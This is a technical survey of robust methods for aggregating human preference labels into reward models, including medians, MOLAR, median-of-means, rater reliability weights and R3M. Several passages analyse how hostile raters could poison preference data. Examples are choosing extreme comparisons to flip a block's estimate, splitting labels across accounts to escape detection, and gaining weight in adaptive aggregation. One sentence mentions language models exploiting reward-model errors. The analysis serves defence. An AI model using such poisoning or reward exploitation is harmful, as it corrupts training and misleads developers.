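It is also doubtful that the plays satisfy the assumption. Huang and colleagues compared every pair of plays on every entry, and 25.8% of these tests rejected equality at the 5% level. If the plays were alike, about 5% would. After allowing for false alarms, two plays differ on at least about 22% of entries, so a typical play must differ from any common centre on at least about 11%. For two-letter sequences, s would be about 74, and with η = 0.2 the counting argument would allow 370 unsafe entries out of 676. Huang and colleagues say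 they don't rigorously know whether the sparse model applies to this text. SHIFT still performed reasonably well here, which suggests that its performance declines gradually when deviations are numerous but mostly small.

### How many labels each rater must give

The condition n ≥ 2^(b+6) ln n requires a lot of data. One-bit messages need about 870 observations per source, and 3-bit messages, enough to name any of eight labels, need about 4,300. The seven-bit messages in the running example need about 94,000 labels from every rater. SHIFT can also pass the centre on to a newcomer with less data than the original sources, but the theorem for that case requires the newcomer to meet the same condition.

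The constants are surely pessimistic, because SHIFT still did well in the Shakespeare test at six and eight bits, where 20,000 observations fell short of the condition. But preference datasets fall short by much more than pessimistic constants could explain. In the benchmark that *CoPL* (2025) uses for personalised reward models, each constructed user supplies 8 annotations, or 16 in the version with more varied preferences.

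The median stops working when each rater gives few labels relative to the number of outcomes. Suppose 100 outcomes are equally likely and each rater gives eight labels. A given outcome is missing from a rater's labels 92% of the time, and the rater's estimate for it is then zero. The median across raters is therefore also zero for essentially every outcome, no matter how many raters take part. A plain average would recover the correct value of 0.01. In this example, the median needs about 70 labels per rater to rise above zero, and considerably more to be accurate.

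## Shared reward weights with sparse individual differences

A table of label frequencies needs a lot of data because each label counts towards only one entry. Reward weights need less because many labels inform the same weight. For example, every comparison between answers of different lengths gives some information about a rater's weight on length. If raters share most of their weights and differ on a few, one can take a median or trimmed mean of the fitted weights instead of the frequencies. Statisticians developed this idea for ordinary regression, using data from different hospitals or countries rather than different raters.

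### Trimmed means and LASSO

Xu and Bastani (2021), in *Multitask Learning and Bandits via Robust Statistics*, open with the example of hospitals that want to predict which patients will be diagnosed with diabetes. A single hospital has few patients to learn from, but a model trained at another hospital can predict poorly for them. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random patient with diabetes above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. A model trained at one hospital scored 0.8 there and between 0.5 and 0.65 at twelve others.

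In their setup there are N hospitals, and each patient at hospital j has d features X and an outcome

Y = X · βⱼ + noise, with βⱼ = β + δⱼ,

where β is the shared list of coefficients and δⱼ has at most s nonzero entries. The shared coefficients can all be nonzero. Only the differences have to be sparse.

The method first fits each hospital's coefficients separately by least squares, then takes the trimmed mean of each coefficient across hospitals. This gives an estimated centre. It then returns to each hospital's own data and picks the coefficients b that minimise

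(average squared prediction error) + λ Σₖ |bₖ − centreₖ|.

This is a form of LASSO, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of coefficients, but here the penalty applies to their distance from the centre. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the solution moves each of the hospital's own coefficients towards the centre by λ/2, stopping at the centre if the gap is smaller than that. With λ = 0.4 and a centre of 0.5, a hospital's own coefficient of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and one of 2.0 becomes 1.8.

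An ordinary average would spoil the second step. The average of N difference vectors with s nonzero entries each can be nonzero in as many as Ns entries. With 13 hospitals and eight differences each, that is up to 104, enough to shift all 77 coefficients in the hospital data. Each hospital would then differ from the estimated centre almost everywhere, and the differences would no longer be sparse, as LASSO requires. The trimmed mean avoids this on every coefficient where few hospitals deviate. There can be only a few coefficients where many hospitals deviate, by the same counting argument that SHIFT uses, and LASSO can correct those from each hospital's own data.

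Xu and Bastani's main theorem gives a useful guarantee only when there are many hospitals. Its failure probability contains the term 3d·exp(−Nη²/9), where d is the number of features, N is the number of hospitals, and η must be below one half. With 77 features, this term exceeds 1 unless N is at least 196, so the theorem guarantees nothing for 13 hospitals. For raters with 50 reward weights, 95% confidence would take at least 289 raters. Each hospital or rater also needs at least as many observations as coefficients, or its least-squares fit is not unique.

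### Replacing the trimmed mean with a median

Huang and colleagues later improved on this with a method called MOLAR, which applies SHIFT's median and comparison steps to regression coefficients. The allowed gap grows with the coefficient's standard error, so a poorly measured coefficient has to be further from the centre before MOLAR treats the difference as real.

The trimmed mean has its best guarantee when the trimming share is √(s/d), so choosing the share requires knowing s in advance, while the median needs no such setting. The trimmed mean also applies the same share to every coefficient, including those on which nearly all sources agree and less trimming would be more accurate.

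Suppose there are 400 raters and 50 weights, each rater differs from the shared weights in two of them, and each rater supplies n observations. The table gives the order of the total absolute error in one rater's weights, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the noise level.

| Method | Error | Value here, divided by √n |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | d/√n | 50 |
| Average, then LASSO | min(Ns, d)/√n + d/√(Nn) | 52.5 |
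| Trimmed mean, then LASSO | √(sd/n) + d/√(Nn) | 12.5 |
| Median, then comparison (MOLAR) | s/√n + d/√(Nn) | 4.5 |

The rates in the first two rows are lower bounds on the worst case, and those in the last two are upper bounds. The table omits averaging all the fits without a further step, because the error of that method never falls below the total size of the rater's own differences, however much data is collected. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can beat MOLAR's rate in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

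MOLAR also tolerates a few sources that differ from the centre on everything, because the bound for an ordinary source depends on the average number of differences across sources. If one of the 400 raters differs from the centre on all 50 weights, the average rises only from 2 to 2.12. The bound therefore partly extends from raters who each deviate on a few entries to pools in which a few raters are bad throughout.

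MOLAR uses a weighted median, which gives more weight to sources with more data and less noise. This makes sense for hospitals, but on a labelling platform a hostile rater could gain influence by submitting more labels, and a rater with over half the total weight would determine every coefficient. The theorem limits how unequal the sources can be, but a developer worried about hostile raters would do better to weight all raters equally or cap their weights.

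### Thirteen hospitals and fifteen countries

Xu and Bastani checked the sparsity assumption on medical records from 13 hospitals. They fitted a linear model with 77 features at each hospital and estimated the centre with a trimmed mean. They then used 500 random draws of the training data to test which differences from the centre were distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. No hospital had more than eight such differences, or about a tenth of its coefficients, and the features that differed varied from hospital to hospital.

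This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. These hospitals had a median of only 301 patients, so with 77 coefficients to estimate, the tests can easily miss a real difference. At the 5% level, the 77 tests would also flag about four coefficients per hospital even if no hospital differed at all. The choice of features probably also reduced the number of differences found, because Xu and Bastani had first narrowed 184 features to about 80 by keeping those that predicted diabetes at other providers. A feature that matters at only one or two hospitals would tend to drop out at that stage.

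The prediction results don't depend on the differences being exactly sparse. At two hospitals, with 301 and 246 patients, the trimmed-mean method improved on separate fits by 3.7% and 8%. Pooling all the patients also beat separate fits, but by less. A method that assumes a low-rank structure, where each hospital's coefficients combine a few shared patterns, did poorly.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the 2012 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. They predicted mathematics scores from 57 student features in 15 countries. As a percentage of the error from fitting each country separately, the average error was 106% for pooling, 81% for the trimmed-mean method and 77% for MOLAR. Pooling therefore did worse than separate fits, although it often did best on the Shakespeare test. MOLAR had the lowest error in eight countries and the trimmed-mean method in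 six. The gap between these two methods is much smaller than their worst-case rates suggest, so I don't think the choice between them matters much in practice.

Xu and Bastani simulated the trimmed-mean method with 15 sources, 40 features and five differences per source. Its error was highest when the deviations were moderately concentrated. The error was low when all sources deviated on the same few features, because LASSO then had few coefficients to correct, and also when the deviations were scattered, because trimming removed them. Raters who agree on most things but split over a handful of contested topics could well produce moderately concentrated deviations.

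### From regression to preference labels

For a reward model, let φ(A) be the list of features of response A. The natural translation gives rater i the weights w + δᵢ, where δᵢ has at most s nonzero entries, and puts them into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ((w + δᵢ) · (φ(A) − φ(B))).

Fitting it would take three steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights by logistic regression on that rater's own comparisons.
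2. Take the median of each weight across raters as the estimated centre, ŵ.
3. For each rater, find the weights v that maximise the log-likelihood of the rater's labels minus λ Σₖ |vₖ − ŵₖ|, or apply MOLAR's comparison rule.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also takes a coordinate-wise median of per-rater fits, but it does so to defend against misreporting and doesn't assume sparse differences.

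Xu and Bastani's theorems don't cover this model because they assume a linear outcome, and the researchers fitted linear models even for the yes-or-no diabetes diagnosis. Huang and colleagues come closer with an appendix that extends MOLAR to generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and states the same error rate as in the linear case. Logistic regression meets the appendix's conditions if the boundedness requirement refers to the curvature of the log-likelihood, which for a logistic model never exceeds 1/4 per unit of squared feature difference. But the result holds only when every source has a "sufficiently large" number of observations, which they don't quantify, and they omit the final proof as a routine adaptation. For small samples, they suggest that the problem "may require entirely different algorithmic designs".

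The third step has better support when taken alone. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies a single reward model whose weights are mostly zero, fitted to Bradley–Terry labels on fixed features. With k nonzero weights out of d, the best achievable squared error falls from order d/n to order k·log(d/k)/n. For 4,096 features and ten nonzero weights, the numerator falls from 4,096 to about 60. A LASSO-type penalty nearly achieves this rate under a condition on the features. If the shared weights were known exactly, estimating one rater's differences from them would be almost the same problem, so a penalty on differences should work with preference labels too. This is an inference, because Yao and colleagues assume that the shared weights are sparse and do not model differences between raters.

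Sparsity also depends on which features the developer uses to describe the responses. Suppose two features are length and number of examples, and a rater differs from the centre only on length. If the developer instead records the sum and the difference of these features, the same rater differs on both weights. The predictions are the same, but the rater's deviations are no longer sparse. A rater could plausibly differ on only a few named features, such as length or caution. But a language model learns its internal features in training, and one human quirk may not correspond to a single one of them.

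### When each rater has few labels

The first step is the weak one because it needs a usable fit for every rater. MOLAR's linear theorem requires at least a constant times d·ln d observations per source, where d is the number of weights. Even if the constant were 1, each rater would have to provide about 200 labels for 50 weights and about 34,000 for 4,096 weights.

When a rater has fewer labels than weights and none of the comparisons are redundant, some set of weights reproduces all of the rater's picks. Doubling those weights makes the picks more probable, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood and a logistic fit fails. This happens with 20 such comparisons and 50 weights, whether or not the rater is honest.

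The earlier example, with a single weight on length and answers one unit apart, has the same problem. Suppose every rater's true weight is 2, so each picks the longer answer 88% of the time. With five labels each, 53% of raters pick the longer answer every time, so their fitted weights are infinite. In a large pool, the median is therefore infinite too, even though every rater is honest. With 20 labels each, only 8% of the fits are infinite, but the median settles at 2.2. Pooling the labels would recover the true weight in both cases. Adding raters only brings the median closer to the median of the distribution of single-rater fits, which is above the true weight when each rater gives so few labels.

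Limiting the size of the weights, as Yao and colleagues do, makes every fit finite but doesn't make the fits accurate. When some set of weights reproduces all of a rater's picks, the best fit within the limit lies at the limit, so its overall size reflects the developer's choice of limit and not the rater's preferences. Penalizing large weights has a similar effect. Either way, the raters' fits share a distortion that the median cannot remove.

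If some raters have given many labels, the developer can estimate the centre from them alone. Xu and Bastani do this by leaving a hospital with very little data out of the trimmed mean and using its data only for the LASSO step. The hospital's error is then of order s/√n and depends only logarithmically on the total number of features. With raters, only the most prolific would determine the centre, and they may not be typical.

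### Median-of-means over groups of raters

The developer can also group raters before fitting. Suppose 900 raters give 20 labels each. The developer assigns the raters at random to 30 blocks of 30, fits one reward model to the 600 labels in each block, and takes the median of each weight across the 30 models. With 50 weights, a block has 12 labels per weight, so a usable fit is much more likely. All of a rater's labels must stay in the same block, or one hostile rater's 20 labels could affect 20 of the 30 blocks.

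In the worst case, each hostile rater ruins a different block. Fewer than half the blocks may be ruined, so the method withstands 14 hostile raters out of 900, or 1.6%. Other block sizes give a different balance:

| Blocks | Raters per block | Labels per block | Hostile raters withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 20 | 449 (49.9%) |
| 100 | 9 | 180 | 49 (5.4%) |
| 30 | 30 | 600 | 14 (1.6%) |
| 10 | 90 | 1,800 | 4 (0.4%) |
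| 3 | 300 | 6,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

With 4,096 weights, even 600 labels per block would be too few for a finite fit. Each block would need at least 205 raters to exceed 4,096 labels, which allows only four blocks, enough to protect against a single hostile rater.

With 14 hostile raters, the estimate's error is still bounded, but it can be large. If all 14 push a weight upwards, the median becomes the average of the two highest clean blocks' estimates. This is about 1.5 standard deviations of one block's estimate above the centre, or roughly eight times the standard error of a fit to all the data. Proofs of accuracy allow fewer corrupted blocks. The proof in *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) relies on at least 90% of the blocks being free of corrupted data, which here would allow three hostile raters.

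Random assignment helps a little, because some hostile raters will share a block. On average, it takes about 20 hostile raters to reach half of the 30 blocks. The gain can't be much larger than this in general. De Juan and Mazuelas show in a proof that an attacker who corrupts points at random still reaches, with a fixed probability, a number of blocks proportional to the number of corrupted points.

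Whether one hostile rater ruins a block depends on which answers that rater compares. In the earlier example, the answers differ in length by one unit and honest raters pick the longer one 62% of the time. A hostile rater who always picks the longer answer supplies 20 of the block's 600 labels and raises its weight from 0.49 to 0.54, an increase smaller than the block's standard error of 0.08. If the hostile rater's 20 comparisons are instead between answers that differ by 20 units, and the rater always picks the shorter one, the block's weight falls to −0.07. One rater in 30 is then enough to remove the group's preference for length from the estimate. Raters who can write their own prompts are therefore more dangerous, because they can influence which answers they compare.

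If each hostile rater does only limited damage, a block can count as good even when it contains some of them. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses a similar argument for a different estimation problem. Its adversary corrupts data without knowing how the learner will shuffle them, so most blocks have a share of bad points close to the overall share. This allows far more contamination than the worst-case count, but it doesn't eliminate the damage. With 90 hostile raters who always pick the longer of two answers one unit apart, a typical block contains three of them and has a weight of about 0.65 instead of 0.49. The median of the blocks and the weight from pooling all the labels are also about 0.65.

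Grouping raters into blocks also brings back averaging among honest raters. Suppose 20% of raters have a weight of 2 on length and the rest have 0.5. With plenty of labels from each rater, the median across raters would be 0.5. A typical block of 30 raters includes six from the minority, and its fitted weight is about 0.73, as is the median across blocks. Some developers may prefer this because it gives the minority some influence. But it is the same blending that Xu and Bastani introduced the trimmed mean to avoid, and it makes individual differences from the centre less sparse. Those differences would be hard to estimate in any case. With 20 labels from one rater, the standard error of their weight on length is about 0.46, so a weight of 0.5 is hard to distinguish from a weight of 1.

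Taking a median over reward models fitted to separate blocks of raters appears to be only a proposal so far. The nearest existing practice is to take the median score of an ensemble of reward models, as in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which tests ensembles as a defence against language models that exploit a reward model's errors. Its reward models differ in their random seeds but train on the same preference data, so a hostile rater's labels would be used to train all of them. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), users train reward models on their own devices and a server combines them, so a median over groups of users would be easy to add. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines the rewards reported by different groups, and its adaptive rule gives more weight to groups whose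 past rewards were low. This is meant to help groups the model has served badly, but a hostile group could gain weight by reporting low rewards.

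## Crowdsourced comparisons in which a few raters deviate

A median limits an unusual rater's effect on the result, but it doesn't identify the rater or explain the behaviour. If most raters share one set of preferences and only a few depart from it, a statistician can instead give every rater personal parameters and penalise those parameters so heavily that nearly all become zero. The nonzero parameters show which raters are unusual and how they differ. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to crowdsourced comparisons of faces, distorted images and colleges.

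### Common scores, personal deviations and click bias

Suppose a rater sees item i on the left and item j on the right. Write y = 1 if the rater picks the left item and y = −1 for the right one. The model is

y = (θᵢ + δᵢ) − (θⱼ + δⱼ) + γ + noise.

All raters share the scores θ. Each rater also has a list of deviations δ, with one entry per item, and a click bias γ, which is positive for a rater who tends to click left.

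Without δ and γ, the model is HodgeRank, an older method that fits common scores by least squares. Raters' combined answers often contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, that no set of scores can reproduce. HodgeRank measures how much of the data is cyclic, and the extended model attributes the cycles to personal rankings, click bias and noise.

With 94 raters and 30 faces there are 2,914 personal parameters, so a lot depends on the penalty:

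Σ |γ| + Σ ‖δ‖,

where both sums run over raters and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of a rater's squared deviations. This group penalty acts on the whole list at once. In the fitting procedure each rater has a list of running totals z, and the rater's deviations are all exactly zero while the length of z is at most 1. Above that, δ is proportional to (1 − 1/‖z‖)z. For example, a rater with z = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.87, gets no deviations at all. A rater with z = (3, 0.1, 0) keeps about two thirds of every entry, including the small one. Xu and Bastani's LASSO step would remove small entries one at a time. The group penalty therefore suits a pool in which few raters deviate, but those few may differ from the rest on everything.

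### The order in which raters appear

The fitting procedure, Linearized Bregman Iteration, starts with the ordinary HodgeRank scores and no personal parameters. It then repeats three steps:

1. Refit the common scores after subtracting the current deviations and click biases from the labels.
2. Add a small multiple of the remaining errors to each rater's running totals.
3. Apply the threshold to get new deviations and click biases.

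The totals grow fastest for raters whose answers the common scores predict badly, so these raters cross the threshold first. If the procedure runs long enough, every rater gets personal parameters and the model overfits. Xu and colleagues choose the stopping point by cross-validation: they hold back some labels and stop where the model predicts them best.

The order also depends on how many labels a rater gives. For click bias, if the platform places items at random, score differences roughly cancel over a rater's comparisons, and the rater's total effect grows in proportion to the gap between left and right clicks. The college data fit this calculation, as the first ten raters to appear have gaps of 148, 127, 122, 71, 51, 50, 45, 38, 35 and 34. The fourth rater leaned only mildly, with 253 left clicks and 324 right clicks, yet appeared before someone who clicked left all 45 times. An early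 appearance means a rater has a large total effect on the data, but it isn't necessarily strong evidence of carelessness.

In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) choose which raters to flag by adding a decoy for each rater's click-bias term. The decoys imitate the correlations among the real terms but have no true effect, so the number of decoys that appear early indicates how many flagged raters are false alarms. In simulations with 50 biased raters among 150 and a false-alarm target of 10%, the method found 48 to 50 of the biased raters, and 10% to 13% of its flags were false. On the face data, it flagged 17 of the 94 raters. One of them had clicked left 32 times and right 48 times, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. One or two of the 17 are probably unbiased, so a flag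 is a reason to check a rater's work but is not enough to justify a ban.

### Faces, images and colleges

The face raters picked the older of two people, the image raters picked the better-quality picture, and the college raters picked the one they would rather attend. Xu and colleagues fitted both models to 70% of the comparisons, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

| Data | Items | Raters | Comparisons | HodgeRank error | Mixed-effects error |
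|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face ages | 30 | 94 | 14,011 | 0.572 | 0.446 |
| Image quality | 240 | 342 | 52,043 | 0.514 | 0.324 |
| Colleges | 261 | 340 | 8,823 | 0.822 | 0.720 |

The image errors are for one of the 15 original pictures. All the errors appear to be mean squared errors on labels of 1 and −1, so a model that always predicted 0 would score 1. *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), an extension of this work, reports the share of answers predicted wrongly, which is easier to interpret. That share fell from 31.1% with HodgeRank to 25.6% with a Bradley–Terry version of the mixed-effects model for the college data, and from 18.7% to 7.1% for the image data.

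These figures measure how well a model predicts individual raters' answers, not how well it recovers the common ranking. One image rater clicked left in all 96 comparisons. A common ranking mispredicts about half of those answers, and adding a click-bias term corrects all the errors. If such raters supplied a tenth of the labels, learning their habit would cut the share of wrong predictions by about five percentage points even if the common ranking stayed the same. That gain would not help a developer who wants one reward model for everyone. The face data would have allowed a better test, because the true ages are known, but Xu and colleagues report only prediction errors. In an example they give, the common ranking puts a 46-year-old above a 51-year-old, while a rater far from the consensus orders the pair correctly.

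Raters who give few labels also tend to escape detection. The college raters averaged only 26 comparisons each across 261 colleges, and the model flagged only seven people as having distinct preferences. Xu and colleagues say that others with fairly large deviations went undetected because they had given too few answers. In the 2018 paper, the linear version flagged nine people on the same data, and the Bradley–Terry version flagged more. The number of flags is therefore a poor estimate of how many raters deviate. A rater could also easily avoid detection by splitting answers across several accounts, which would have the same effect on the common ranking. Two hundred left clicks from one account produce a gap of 200, but the same clicks spread over 20 accounts produce gaps of 10, and each account takes about 20 times as long to appear.

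### The default left button

In the image data, the ten raters with the strongest click bias all favoured the left, and seven of them never clicked right. If each had chosen a side by tossing a coin, all ten would land on the same side about once in 500 tries. Xu and colleagues checked the platform and found that it preselected the left button, so a lazy rater could submit answers without choosing. Among the ten most biased college raters, six favoured the left and four the right.

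Methods that treat each wrong label as an independent outlier, as the reward-learning method R3M does, can't represent errors that come from a few raters. A rater who always clicks left agrees with the common ranking about half the time, so about half of their labels look correct and the rest look like scattered mistakes.

Fitting a separate click bias for each rater picks up the most biased raters, but it doesn't represent the shared cause either, because the penalty assumes that most raters have no bias. If the default gave many people a slight lean to the left, few of them would cross the threshold. The lean mostly adds noise when placement is random, but if one AI system's answers always appeared on the left, it would raise that system's score, and recruiting more raters wouldn't help. If placement varied, a single position term shared by all raters could estimate the lean even with few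 labels per person, though removing the default is simpler.

The linear model also misclassified click bias as unusual preferences. Of the first ten image raters it flagged for personal rankings, nine were people who clicked one side almost every time. Xu and colleagues explain that, to reproduce a label that is always 1, a linear model has to cancel the common scores, so it sets δ to −θ as well as γ to 1. The Bradley–Terry version needs only a large γ and no personal ranking. With γ = 6, the predicted probability of a left click is at least 98% for any score difference between −2 and 2. This error is another reason to be careful about extending results for linear models to preference labels.

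### One reliability weight per rater

The mixed-effects model needs a separate deviation for each item to describe a rater who reverses every preference. The reliability β introduced earlier, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, describes such a rater with one number. A rater with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a negative β systematically prefers the worse item. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate the scores and the reliabilities together by alternating small improvements to each.

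Their simulations had 20 items and nine raters, three of them more accurate than the other six. In the adversarial version, one rater from the more accurate group and two from the other group had negative reliabilities. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that the estimated ranking orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. The table gives averages over 100 runs in which reliabilities had magnitude 2.5 in the more accurate group and 0.25 in the other.

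| Labels per rater | Adversarial raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | With reliability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 | 0 of 9 | 0.767 | 0.850 |
| About 300 | 3 of 9 | 0.443 | 0.852 |
| About 76 | 0 of 9 | 0.575 | 0.665 |
| About 76 | 3 of 9 | 0.246 | 0.614 |

With 300 labels each, the adversaries did not reduce the weighted method's performance. A rater who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, once the model can distinguish them.

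With 76 labels, the method may sometimes return a reversed ranking. Changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so the labels can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse. Jin and colleagues start every reliability at 1, which assumes that most raters are trustworthy, and their convergence proof requires a starting point close to the truth. In the last row of the table, the spread across runs is 0.26, compared with 0.09 without adversaries. From the lower average and wider spread, I infer that roughly four of the 100 runs may have produced a reversed ranking. This would matter a great deal in practice, since a reversed reward model is worse than none.

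Gains on real data were much smaller. When 199 workers compared the populations of 15 countries, tau rose from 0.752 to 0.790, so the weighted method ordered 94 of the 105 pairs correctly instead of 92. Tau rose from 0.347 to 0.376 when 624 workers compared the reading difficulty of texts. These figures measure recovery of a true ranking, unlike the errors in the mixed-effects study. However, each is the best result from four settings of a tuning parameter, and a developer without the true ranking couldn't have known which setting to choose.

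An older model, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a fixed probability of reversing the label that a Bradley–Terry rater would give. A rater who reverses 20% of labels does so even when one answer is far better, whereas under a reliability weight mistakes become rare as the difference grows. In Jin and colleagues' simulations the two models performed about equally well. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, note that Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to set its starting reliabilities. Their own method avoids this. For each of a rater's labels, let d be the current reward of the item the rater picked minus that of the rejected item. The method updates the rater's reliability to

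β = Σd / (2 Σκd²),

where κ is a number of at most 1/4 that it recalculates from its current predictions. A rater who usually picks items with high rewards gets a positive β. For someone who always clicks left, the differences roughly cancel and β is close to zero, so the weight removes most of that rater's influence without identifying click bias as the cause. Repeating the updates raises the likelihood until it levels off, though not necessarily at the true values.

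Similar weights are now used in language-model training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each rater gives each kind of wrong label and scales the training updates accordingly. *RE-PO* (2025) first weights each label roughly by its rater's reliability, and later also by how strongly the language model's predictions support the label. Its proof that the true reliabilities can be recovered assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences, which is the goal of training.

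Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, also avoid weights, by choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise orderings from the raters. Raters can differ greatly in accuracy, but the guarantee requires every rater to be more likely right than wrong on every pair, so it does not cover adversarial raters.

### Trust, ignore or invert

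*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies signed weights to reward models that train simulated robots. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns one reward network from experts' comparisons of clips of the robot's behaviour, and one trust value for each expert. The trust value plays the same role as β. Labels that agree with the current reward raise an expert's trust, labels that oppose it lower trust, eventually below zero, and random labels on average move trust back towards zero.

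This is circular, since the method judges experts by a reward that it learns from those same experts. To get started, it sets the reward to zero for every clip and gives all experts equal trust. The first update is then close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the larger camp determines its direction. Three further measures keep training stable:

- The method rescales trust so that the most trusted or most distrusted expert always has a value of size 1.
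- It weights each expert's effect on the reward by the size of their trust a second time, so an expert at 0.5 has roughly a quarter of the influence of one at 1.
- It holds trust fixed when it updates the reward, and holds the reward fixed when it updates trust.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the starting point with four simulated experts. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs.

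| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With every possible mixture of ten reliable, adversarial and random experts, the zero start succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. It was near chance when their numbers were equal, and it picked the reversed reward when there were more adversaries. The random experts had little effect on this boundary. A median across experts is weaker here. With three reliable experts, one adversary and six who answer at random, the median of their fitted weights is close to zero, but signed trust can usually still find the right direction. Signed trust relies on adversaries being consistent. An expert who reversed only a quarter or half of the labels ended up with trust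 near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored that expert.

The robot experiments also used simulated experts, usually three reliable ones and one who systematically preferred the worse clip. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, the robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the same training system with equal weights, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the alternatives at most 570. The differences were smaller when the fourth expert was random instead of adversarial.

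An adversary could be more useful than a random expert. In a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one adversary, the score after 500 comparisons was 533, compared with 263 when a third random expert replaced the adversary. The same pattern appeared in three of four such pairs of settings at low budgets. Each setting had only five runs, and the gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons.

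Hosseini and colleagues prove that if experts label enough of the same comparisons, the labels determine the reward and the trust values, except for the overall sign and a constant added to the reward. The proof doesn't cover the robot experiments, because each expert labelled separate clips and only the shared reward network connected one expert's labels to another's.

### When inverting a rater is unsafe

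Inverting a rater's comparisons makes sense only if all the raters are judging the same thing and the model correctly identifies which raters are reversed. If reversed raters outnumber reliable ones, the model inverts the reliable ones. Hosseini and colleagues also warn against inversion where people hold legitimately different values, because it could override a valid minority view.

Suppose eight of ten raters pick the longer answer 62% of the time and the other two pick the shorter one 62% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of labels from each rater gives a weight on length of 0.29, so the two have some influence. Ignoring their labels or inverting them gives 0.49, but inversion also counts the labels as extra evidence for long answers, so the developer becomes more confident in a preference that these two people reject. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says developers have to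 decide, among other things, whether to remove someone from the pool for giving too many unexpected responses. It finds that developers handle such decisions in strikingly different ways and often don't state their reasons. Inverting a rater's labels goes further than removing the rater and needs a stronger justification.

A single weight also works badly for raters who deviate only on some topics. If a rater opposes the majority on 70 comparisons about politics and correctly spots factual errors in another 30, the overall weight may well be negative. Inverting the rater's labels then makes the 30 correct ones wrong. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust values to future work. Experiments with simulated experts also can't show whether real raters divide into a reliable majority and a separate bad minority.

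Small samples are also a danger. An honest rater who picks the better answer 62% of the time will pick the worse one more often than not in 14% of samples of eight labels. With 100 labels, this falls to about 0.5%. Inverting an honest rater's labels by mistake is worse than ignoring them, because it turns good labels into bad data instead of only wasting them. It therefore seems sensible to treat negative weights as zero by default, and to invert a rater's labels only after collecting many of them and testing the rater on comparisons with known, objective answers.

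## R3M and the treatment of a few wrong labels as outliers

Weighting raters or inverting their labels requires a record of who gave each label. Without that record, a developer can still check whether a particular label looks like a mistake. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called R3M, which attaches a penalised correction to each label on the assumption that only a few labels are wrong.

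### One offset per label

Call the reward of the answer a label favours, minus the reward of the other answer, the label's margin m. Under the Bradley–Terry model the label has probability σ(m). R3M changes this to σ(m + δ), where the offset δ belongs to that label alone, and looks for the rewards and offsets that minimise the sum over all labels of

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

For fixed rewards, each offset is a separate problem in one variable. A negative offset would make the label less probable and incur a penalty as well, so it never helps. A positive offset lowers the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. It pays to increase δ until the two rates are equal, which happens when σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ. Solving for δ gives

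δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}.

Training alternates between this formula and an ordinary gradient step on the reward model, so the offsets add almost nothing to the cost.

In the gradient step, each label pushes its margin m up with a force of 1 − σ(m + δ), where δ is the label's offset. We call this force the label's pull. Without offsets, the pull is σ(−m), which approaches 1 when the reward model strongly contradicts the label. With offsets, it is the smaller of σ(−m) and λ.

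| Margin | Standard fit | R3M, λ = 0.1 | R3M, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

In a standard fit, one label at margin −3 has as much influence as twenty labels at margin 3. With λ = 0.1, it has about as much influence as two such labels. Huber's loss for ordinary regression works similarly, switching from a squared to a linear penalty once the error is large.

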